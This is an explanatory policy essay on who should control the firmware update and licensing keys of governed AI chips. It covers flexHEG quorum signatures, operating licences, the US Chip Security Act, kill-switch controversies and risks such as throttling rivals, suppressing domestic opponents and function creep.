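# Who should hold the update keys for governed AI chips

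## What update keys control in a governed AI chip

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The most advanced models need many thousands of these chips working together in data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. Several researchers have therefore proposed building rules for AI into them. A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in hardware or firmware that can verify or restrict how its owner uses it. For example, it might block the training of a model beyond a certain amount of computation. Nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years, so the proposals make the rules replaceable. The chip accepts new rules if the right parties have approved them with digital signatures.

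Update keys are the secret keys that produce those signatures. A key holder is any party with a key, and a chip's update authority is the group of parties whose signatures it requires. Whoever controls enough keys can stop a very large number of chips or change what they may compute. Who should have that control depends first on what a signature can make a chip do.

### Signatures, firmware and secure boot

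A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the file since. The public key can't produce signatures, so a manufacturer can safely store it in every chip it sells. In practice, the signer signs a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

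*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes firmware as the code responsible for a device's lower-level functioning. An owner can easily replace ordinary software, but a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot alone would still accept an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is also valid. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a minimum version number in the chip's protected memory. The number can only go up, and the chip will not run any version below it.

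Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, now an older data-centre chip, which lists secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. So AI chips already on the market check firmware against a signing key held by the vendor. Petrie notes that a thief who took the manufacturer's private key could make modified firmware look legitimate, and so could an employee persuaded to misuse it. According to Petrie and Aarne, an attacker can also disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment when it verifies the signature, and on a chip without defences against this the check may wrongly pass.

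### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed plan for keeping any single party from holding the signing power is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, originated the concept. In his original version, chips would enforce multilaterally agreed rules on their own. They would report nothing to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could add surveillance.

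A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), set out the idea and gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. In an interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed that each firmware update require signatures from a quorum of k of n authorised parties. They also mentioned a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

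By April 2025 the group had become more cautious. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) judged key parts of the original vision technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent. Complete trust in tamper protection that has never been widely used would also be unjustified, so early devices would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The group therefore widened the term to include chips that verify but do not enforce.

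The hardware has two main parts: a guarantee processor, ideally open-source, and a secure enclosure around both it and the AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and reads the data and instructions going in and out. Its firmware contains whatever rules apply. It can sign claims about what the chip has done and, if its firmware is written to do so, block the chip from working. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one immediately wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this self-destruct mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. In that design, whoever held the update keys could stop the chip from working but could not use them to destroy it.

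Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they roughly estimated that chips with the hardware integrated into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started serious work. Retrofitted parts or firmware changes would be quicker and less secure. A multilateral quorum for AI chips is still a proposal, though vendors already sign firmware.

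### One update, from draft to installation

Suppose the members of an update authority agree to lower the limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one model. Engineers write the new limit into the guarantee processor's firmware and give the key holders the source code and the finished file. Each key holder examines the update, computes the file's hash and signs the hash with its private key. Someone then publishes the file with the signatures, each labelled with its signer's name. The chip's owner can obtain this package by any means, including a memory stick.

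The guarantee processor computes the hash of the file afresh, so a signature for one file is of no use with another. What follows is the part that turns a vendor's update into a multilateral one. Petrie and Aarne give it as a few lines of pseudocode. The program has the firmware file, the labelled signatures, a stored list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It takes the signatures one at a time:

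1. If the signer is not on the stored list, it skips the signature.
2. If it has already counted this signer, it skips the signature.
3. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash and the stored public key. If the signature is valid, it counts the signer.
4. As soon as it has counted k signers, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

A chip might store the public keys of five parties, A to E, and require signatures from three of them to accept an update. Suppose an update arrives with five signatures: one from A, a duplicate of A's, one from B, one from C, and one from an unrecognised party, X.

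| Signature | On the stored list? | Already counted? | Signature check | Signers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | valid | 1 |
| A, duplicate | yes | yes | skipped | 1 |
| X | no | – | skipped | 1 |
| B | yes | no | valid | 2 |
| C | yes | no | valid | 3: update accepted |

If the chip had required four, the same package would have failed, even though it came with five signatures. Without the test for duplicates, A could have approved the update alone by signing three times. The stored list prevents anyone from generating a few key pairs and using them to approve an update without the real key holders. The program counts a signer only after a successful check, so a damaged copy of B's signature followed by a good one still yields one vote for B.

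D and E did not sign, and the chip cannot determine why. They may have objected, lost their keys or never heard of the update. The program has no input for a vote against, so a key holder opposes an update by withholding its signature.

The program also checks only who approved the file, not what the file does. Updates can change the stored list and the number k, as Petrie and Aarne point out, so in this simple version A, B and C could sign firmware that removes D and E from the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update might need different numbers of signatures. Choosing k and n is as much a political matter as a technical one, but the chip does the same simple arithmetic whatever values are chosen.

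### Making an owner install the update

An accepted update has no effect until someone loads it. Whether that matters depends on what the chip is for. If it only produces trustworthy evidence, the owner can be left to choose whether to update. The evidence includes which set of guarantees it covers, so anyone relying on it will see that the chip runs an older version and can reject the result. But if the chip enforces limits, an owner who dislikes a new limit would keep the old firmware, and the limit would bind only those willing to obey it anyway.

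Sending a "stop" command to such a chip will not work either, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down. An owner who blocks messages would then also block the licence renewals the chip needs to keep running normally.

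Petrie's 2024 design shows how little such a licence has to contain. It is a small file with the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, signed by a regulator. His example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles; at two billion cycles a second, that is a little under six days of continuous work. When the chip starts up, or has used up its allowance, it looks for a new licence and checks four things:

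- the licence names this chip
- its number is higher than that of any licence used before
- the allowance is a sensible figure
- the signature matches the regulator's public key

It then records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file twice, and counts down as it works. At zero it halts.

To force updates, Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to each licence. If a chip runs version 7 and the authority releases version 8, every new licence will require version 8. The owner can keep using version 7 until the current licence expires, then must install version 8 or stop using the chip. The chip never has to contact anyone. Licences and updates can arrive through any channel, which matters for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. In Petrie's design, the owner of offline chips could collect their identity numbers and apply for licences by e-mail.

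An owner can ignore an urgent rule until the current licence expires, which could take up to three months if licences last that long. Very short licences make work for every operator and leave all of them dependent on prompt renewal. Owners might also hoard unused licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them or, if the chip measures cycles rather than calendar time, leave it idle to save up its allowance. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that the owner has used the old licences before it issues more. A protected clock on the chip stops owners from saving up allowance while it is idle.

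In the firmware-only version of this scheme, the manufacturer has more control than the regulator because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. It could issue a version with a different regulator's key or no licence check. Petrie suggests that several regulators could be required to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That would guard against the theft of one regulator's key, but it would not restrict whoever signs the firmware.

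### Verification, rulesets and discretionary enforcement

How much power the keys give their holder depends on what the firmware lets the keys do. Petrie and colleagues distinguish several kinds of mechanism, three of which matter most for a key holder.

Verification lets the owner of a chip prove something about its use to others. Guarantee processors could add up signed records of the computation that each chip contributed to a model and certify that the total stayed under an agreed limit, without revealing the total or how the developer trained the model. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips configured this way give states no new coercive power. That seems right as long as the owner is free to refuse updates. But the guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the chip, so the owner still has reason to care who signs the processor's firmware.

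A ruleset goes further by stopping a forbidden computation from running at all. It generally applies to every user, so whoever writes it cannot easily use it against one company or country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an agreement in which chips accept new rules only if all participants, or a large fraction of them, sign. No state could then suddenly free its existing chips from the rules on its own, though one able to manufacture chips could leave gradually by making ungoverned ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules gains great power over the use of the chips with very few resources.

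A "binding commitment" falls between verification and an imposed ruleset. The owner voluntarily locks a rule onto its own chips for a fixed period and can prove this to others.

Discretionary enforcement gives an authority power over particular users. The authority might refuse to renew a developer's licence after a failed audit, or require its own signature on each very large training run. Location checks are another form of discretionary enforcement, since whoever runs the reference stations that chips must contact can decide which places are allowed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar mechanism to supplement export controls, in which a chip could disable itself if it were moved without authorisation, tampered with, or left with a lapsed licence. This would help a state find and disable smuggled chips, and it does not require a quorum of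 rivals.

In practice, the power to set general rules is hard to separate from the power to act against one customer, because the licence that makes everyone install a new rule can also switch off a single customer. How easily this can be done depends on the format. Petrie's licence names a single chip, so the issuer can withhold it from a single owner. The interim report of 2024 describes a blunter method, in which the firmware itself expires, for instance every three months, and every chip needs the next version. If that version is one public file that runs on any chip, nobody can easily deny it to a chosen owner. An authority that is supposed to make only general rules should therefore prefer files that name no device. A firmware file that contained a list of chips to shut down would still pass the signature check, however. Unless the hardware protects a baseline ruleset (a minimum set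 of permitted computations that no update can remove), preventing such an update depends on enough key holders reading the code and declining to sign.

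## Control by a chipmaker or a single government

NVIDIA signs the firmware for its own chips without needing anyone else's approval, so control by one party already exists. A multilateral authority would have to replace this arrangement or build on it. A government that wanted a share of the control could hold its own key, or it could leave the keys with the company and require it by law to sign what the government wants. The second option is easier because most of the legal powers already exist.

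### Why one key holder is attractive

A single key holder can move quickly. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept of his offline licensing scheme, in which a chip halts once it has used up a signed licence, would take about three months, and a sturdier version six. In the best case, he thought, manufacturers could have it on new chips, and by firmware update on chips already sold, within a year. He had no access to the chips' internal designs, so these estimates are rough. But NVIDIA had probably already done something harder in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Those cards had to distinguish one kind of work from another, while a licensed chip only has to count its use and stop when the licence runs out.

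In March 2021 NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver that removed the mining limit from one of the cards. The release didn't need approval from anyone outside the company, so no outsider had a chance to catch the mistake.

If a single holder controls the keys and a licence does not arrive, the chip's owner knows who withheld it. Under a quorum, several parties may have failed to respond, each for its own reasons. How much it helps to know who is responsible depends on the law. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides who may receive advanced chips, exempts most such decisions from the usual federal rules on public rulemaking and court review, so an owner who knows which office refused a licence may still have little chance of overturning the refusal.

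Petrie did not want the chipmaker to decide on licences, because he thought it had a conflict of interest. For example, it would get bad publicity for turning customers away. He would let it distribute licences from its existing servers. He also wanted auditors and outside researchers to test the design, since a chipmaker would want to build it cheaply and disturb its customers as little as possible. So even this minimal scheme has two key holders, the regulator and the chipmaker. If both are in the same country, its government can direct both.

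The United States could readily introduce such a scheme through export-control law. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department can already allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. Petrie suggested that the government might compel owners to install the new firmware on chips already sold or, if it could not, make installation a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases.

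It used this freedom in November 2026. Guests on ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explained that a single 132-page rule required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. A group of rival states would be very unlikely to agree on that rule, let alone quickly.

A department that can tighten the rules on its own can also relax them. The Trump administration had earlier let NVIDIA sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to Chinese customers case by case. Members of Congress from both parties responded with the AI Overwatch Act. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill as introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. That power would be close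 to a veto, and the dispute shows that a "single government" is made up of several bodies that disagree about who should decide.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, offers a security argument for control by individual states. It compares AI chips to uranium and argues that states should know where every high-end chip is, to keep the chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. All the major powers have some interest in this, and it requires no agreement with the terrorists. Between the major powers themselves, the paper relies on deterrence, with each threatening to sabotage another's attempt at AI dominance. This argument supports a chip that its home government can trace or disable after a theft, but it does not give China a reason to buy chips controlled by an American key.

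### What the Chip Security Act requires

The main American bill on the subject was at first closer to an operating licence. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who designed chips, described his plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Regulators would write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

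The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate on 8 May 2025 and in the House a week later, kept the tracking but left out the start-up lock. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House version, and Foster co-sponsored it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It would also have required exporters to report any chip they learned was in an unauthorized location or held by an unauthorized user, and Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

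The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treated that study as a possible route to slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. This was a fair reading because, although the bill ordered only a study of such methods, it would then have required Commerce to impose any additional mechanisms the department judged appropriate, and it did not rule out a kill switch.

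The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the revision with the original bill. The revision extends the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to a year and gives the Commerce Department two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms. Commerce "may" then require those mechanisms, whereas the original wording was "shall". Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure influenced the changes.

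Huizenga offered another version as an amendment in June. Its text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from the original bill in several ways that matter for the control of chips.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on the chip | A reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
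| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What satisfies it | Techniques that verify location | Audits, company attestations, ping-based checks, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
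| Changes to hardware | No limit | No instruction to require physical changes for location checks |

In an audit, someone visits the data centre and counts the chips. In an attestation, an American company or another firm that Commerce trusts periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. Neither needs any new function in the chip.

A ping-based check can test whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. A chip in Shanghai that is supposed to be in Frankfurt would therefore fail the check, unless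 a smuggler has copied the chip's secret key.

A chip keeps running after a failed ping. Under the June text, Commerce could require companies to report the failure, and officials would then have to investigate. The text does not create an operating licence, a government update key or a quorum. If a ping-based check needed new firmware, NVIDIA would write and sign it as it does now. The US government would be instructing NVIDIA, which already holds the key, and foreign governments would have no vote.

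The clause about kill switches is weaker than it looks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording only bars reading the section as *directing* Commerce to require a kill switch, which is not a prohibition on kill switches. Another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws, so the bill gives foreign buyers no firm promise that the American government will never require remote shutdown.

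The bill's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By November 2026 the Senate's version of that Act included the bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the final package with minimal changes. The bill was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

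Foster plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, which would bring back much of his original idea. A separate July 2026 bill on emergency shutdown covers AI models, not chips. It does not settle who controls the hardware, because a company can stop running a model without anyone changing the chip's firmware.

### Can the chips be tracked?

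In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

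Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he sponsors the bill, NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm what he said. But NVIDIA's public conduct is consistent with his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes an earlier NVIDIA statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in.

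On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Eastland reported that the software can track chips for US government audits. No new law required this. NVIDIA changed its terms of business for these customers while it was under heavy political pressure and its chief executive was about to testify before Congress. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general.

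It is much less certain how well tracking would work against determined smugglers. The trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" first, and the campaigners reply that nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. Rehman points out that the bill's audits would be "periodic", not random, so a smuggler with notice could prepare for them. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the US Justice Department charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $510 million worth of servers. The smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy machines and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

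None of this evidence is about shutting chips down. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Act would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them. A government that found a thousand smuggled processors in a foreign data centre would still need the host state's cooperation.

### The H20 and the F-35

Foreign governments began to worry about tracking and remote shutdown before Congress had required either in exported chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market with its performance reduced to meet American export limits. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported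 chips, and claimed that unnamed American experts had called NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such a function.

NVIDIA denied it and, a few days later, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. NVIDIA wrote that its chips have no kill switches and should never have them, because a built-in way to disable a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake.

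One historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted from 1993. The government kept a copy of each device's key so that it could decrypt communications when it had legal authority. Two federal agencies each held half of the copy, and an investigator needed both halves. This did little to reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the same government. Dividing a key achieves little if everyone with a share answers to the same authority. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze also showed that a flaw in the design let users get the encryption while defeating the government's access.

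NVIDIA's argument is much stronger against secret access than against a signed update that the owner knows about. The company already relies on one central control, its own firmware key, and could not deliver trustworthy updates without a similar control. In its statement, NVIDIA accepts monitoring software as long as the customer knows about it and consents. The neoclouds have since had to consent in order to do business with the only supplier of the chips they want.

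NVIDIA denies the allegation that it has hidden a kill switch in its chips, and nobody has produced public evidence of one. There is much better evidence that software can determine roughly where a chip is, including NVIDIA's own product. NVIDIA could stop a chip through new firmware because it signs the firmware, but it would have to write that firmware, and an owner whose chip needs no operating licence could decline to install it. China's regulator had a reasonable concern about what a sole key holder might do later, but presented it as a concern about what was already in the chip.

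Europeans had a similar argument earlier in 2025 about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of their air forces fly or have ordered. After the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine in March, politicians and newspapers asked whether Washington could switch the jets off. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that there was no kill switch, and several European governments repeated this.

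The denial may well be true, but it doesn't address most of the problem. European operators depend on the United States for software, spare parts and the mission data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. If a government lost this support, its jets would gradually become harder to maintain and less useful in combat.

An ordinary AI chip depends less on its maker than an F-35 does. If the maker withdraws support, the chip may miss security fixes and software improvements, but it keeps computing. A chip with an operating licence would be more dependent than the jet, since the maker's government could stop it completely by letting the licence expire. Europeans who dislike their position with the F-35 would have a stronger reason to dislike such a chip, even if its maker had disclosed all of its firmware.

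### Would the leverage last?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can turn this kind of dependence into power. Economic networks that look decentralised often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

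Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American pressure and European sanctions, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

NVIDIA is a central supplier of AI chips and is subject to American law. Location verification would let the US government monitor where the chips are. An operating licence would let it stop chips from running even after it had approved their export, which ordinary export controls cannot do.

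However, Washington does not control the whole supply chain, since the most advanced manufacturing equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML. Congressional leaders attached a third bill, the Match Act, to the same defence package in order to press allies to restrict equipment sales to China. During the negotiations they softened it to let firms like ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

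Farrell and Newman also expected other states to look for ways around a hub once its owner started to use it. For chips, the evidence so far is mixed.

Buyers still take great risks to get American chips. GZERO Media reports that Chinese research institutes and universities acquired restricted NVIDIA chips through 2025 and 2026, as recently as November, and that Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million. The trade in rented computing power shows that the prospect of a remote cut-off does not by itself drive customers away. ChinaTalk estimates that foreign data centres open to Chinese customers supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing before the November rule. A data centre's owner, or the owner's government, can end a customer's access at any moment. These companies accepted that risk, presumably because their other options were worse.

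Press reports in August 2025 described Chinese authorities discouraging companies from buying the H20, soon after the regulator's summons. A Reuters report carried by The Standard cited a company statement from August 2026 that NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. Nobody can say how much of that loss comes from fear of a kill switch, because American rules also prevent NVIDIA from selling its best chips in China, and Beijing wants to promote its own manufacturers whatever NVIDIA puts in its firmware.

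The Chip Security Act seems designed to account for the risk that buyers might switch to foreign chips. Under the text filed with the House Rules Committee, Commerce would assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, did not serve national security, and left a problem with rival foreign chips that existing export powers had not solved. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision. Commerce could also recommend looser export controls for countries that receive chips with the security mechanisms. Buyers who would otherwise get no chips may well accept tracking in order to get them.

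Sole control of the update keys probably gives leverage as long as the alternative chips are clearly worse. Each use of that leverage, or even public discussion of using it, gives buyers a stronger reason to pay more for a less capable chip from elsewhere. Small buyers and private companies may have no practical choice for years, but a large state can start supporting other suppliers, including its own, well before they are competitive.

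A rival's refusal to buy the chips costs some revenue but does not defeat a policy meant to keep advanced chips away from that rival. It does defeat a policy meant to limit dangerous AI development everywhere, because the rival will train its models on chips that American keys do not control. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, so a foreign government asked to accept American tracking, and perhaps later an American licence, would have no assurance that American developers faced the same limits.

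## Deciding what the keys may authorise

Dividing the keys among several states would stop any one of them from acting alone, but they could still agree on a harmful update, and a chip installs any update with enough valid signatures. So before deciding who gets a key, we should decide what the keys should be unable to do, however many holders sign. That depends on how people might misuse them.

### Throttling a rival's chips

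A majority of the key holders could use an update to target one state without naming it. Aarne and Petrie point out that they could write a rule that slows down a type of AI chip, or a kind of model, used mainly by that state. Every governed chip would apply the same rule, but only that state would suffer much from it. The motive might be a political quarrel, or a wish to make the leading AI developer share its technology.

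To use the keys against a state, the key holders need the power to write general rules, the power to make owners install them, and enough signatures without that state's. A state that can block updates by itself is therefore safe from this, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on such a veto. Smaller states probably couldn't get one and would have to rely on limits built into the chip.

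Some people may want a large majority to have this power so that it could restrain a state that was pulling dangerously far ahead in AI. That purpose is reasonable, but it makes the abuse hard to define, because the two sides would disagree about whether an update was arms control or blackmail.

Whoever runs the reference servers for location checks could do similar harm without signing any update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips trust the servers of several states. They also suggest that chips send anonymous requests, so that a server can't ignore one device. They admit, though, that the operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests.

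### Cutting off opponents at home

A government with the sole right to issue operating licences for individual chips could shut down the computers of a newspaper, a university or an opposition party without a new rule, by refusing them licences. Aarne and Petrie describe such a design, in which every device needs a licence from the government of the country where it runs, and that government could refuse one without agreement from anyone abroad.

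Such a government can already send the police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. But a raid involves many people, some of whom may refuse or talk to journalists, whereas one office can quietly withhold a licence.

Castro objects to licences on these grounds in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He thinks the possibility of a shutdown would worry American users as well as foreign ones. He adds that American officials have raised the same concern about China, fearing it might remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States.

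Advanced AI would make this power more dangerous. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. For example, it could strengthen autocratic regimes through surveillance, or automate so much work that people come to depend on companies and governments. A ruler who could use AI to do the work of officials and soldiers would need fewer people to cooperate. If that ruler could also switch off everyone else's chips, opponents would lose access to AI just when the government was gaining most from it. This is a reason not to give a single office control of licensing, even in a country with a trustworthy government, because a later government would inherit the power.

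Many supporters of governing AI through computing power accept that it carries risks of this kind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by 19 researchers, lists threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, economic harm and the concentration of power. GovAI's summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, says that "some things are better ungoverned" and warns that such controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

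Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. A government could then disable a chip only if all the others also refused to license it, and a company cut off at home could apply abroad. However, any one of those states could also keep chips running that all the others wanted to stop, including chips belonging to its own rule-breakers. The protection would fail if governments traded favours by ignoring licence applications from each other's dissidents, and the home government would still control the chips' electricity supply.

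### Rules that favour established companies

Companies could misuse the system without holding a key if they had influence over the text of the rules and the key holders were willing to sign it. They would probably have that influence, because few people outside the largest AI and chip companies know how very large training runs work. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes computing power as monopolised at important points in the supply chain by one firm or a handful. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might even have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

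A rule can look neutral and still favour the companies that are already ahead. Suppose chips stop any training run above a certain size unless the developer carries out a standard set of safety tests. A large developer already has a team for this, while a start-up would have to hire one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold applies to more and more models as the technology advances, until it reaches small firms that can't afford to comply. An established company could therefore burden smaller competitors by opposing every proposal to raise the threshold, without lobbying for a stricter rule.

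Chipmakers might also find commercial uses for the licences. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. They suggest that hardware mechanisms could help chip designers enforce their terms of service, for instance by stopping customers from building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming chips, and they present this as an incentive for companies to adopt the technology. But it gives customers a reason to be suspicious, since a mechanism introduced for international security would also protect the higher price of data-centre chips.

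The research has had close ties to the industry. Several of the 2024 paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and GovAI says it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

### Spreading to ordinary computing

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purpose that justified it. An authority created to stop dangerous training runs could also enforce rules about copyright, encryption or political speech, if it had the power to write general rules of any kind and a quorum willing to sign them. Governments that disagree about AI safety might still agree on some of these rules. Enforcing them on phones and laptops would also require manufacturers to build guarantee processors into those devices, because an update can't add hardware.

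American export controls show how a narrow rule can grow. Ball recounts that the Biden administration began by restricting a small range of chips for China, an approach it called "small yard, high fence". Within about two years it was trying to regulate the spread of advanced AI models and large computing clusters across the world. Buyers had obtained chips through other countries, so the controls had to extend to those countries too. A similar logic would apply to governed chips. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the authority would have to lower its limits or cover more hardware just to keep the original rule effective.

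Ball's strongest objection is to chips that inspect their own computations for misuse. He grants them one real advantage, which is that they could monitor users of open models. Developers can't do this themselves, because anyone can download and run the models. But he argues that the mechanism would at least be a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch everything the chips did. As a precedent, he cites an American law that requires telephone companies to build in access for police wiretaps. He says Chinese hackers got into American telecommunications networks at least partly through that access.

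The comparison is fair in that anyone who breaks into an official means of access can use it. It fits a quorum less well, because a thief would have to steal keys from several holders, and owners could examine the published update before installing it. But an attacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor might not need any keys, and every chip of that design would have the same flaw.

Ball also expects strict controls to push AI into a kind of underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey covered office software, so it is weak evidence of who would evade a chip rule. Gomes favours hardware-level governance and argues that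 restrictions drive people into unmonitored channels mainly when they have no supervised alternative.

### Would governments impose oversight anyway?

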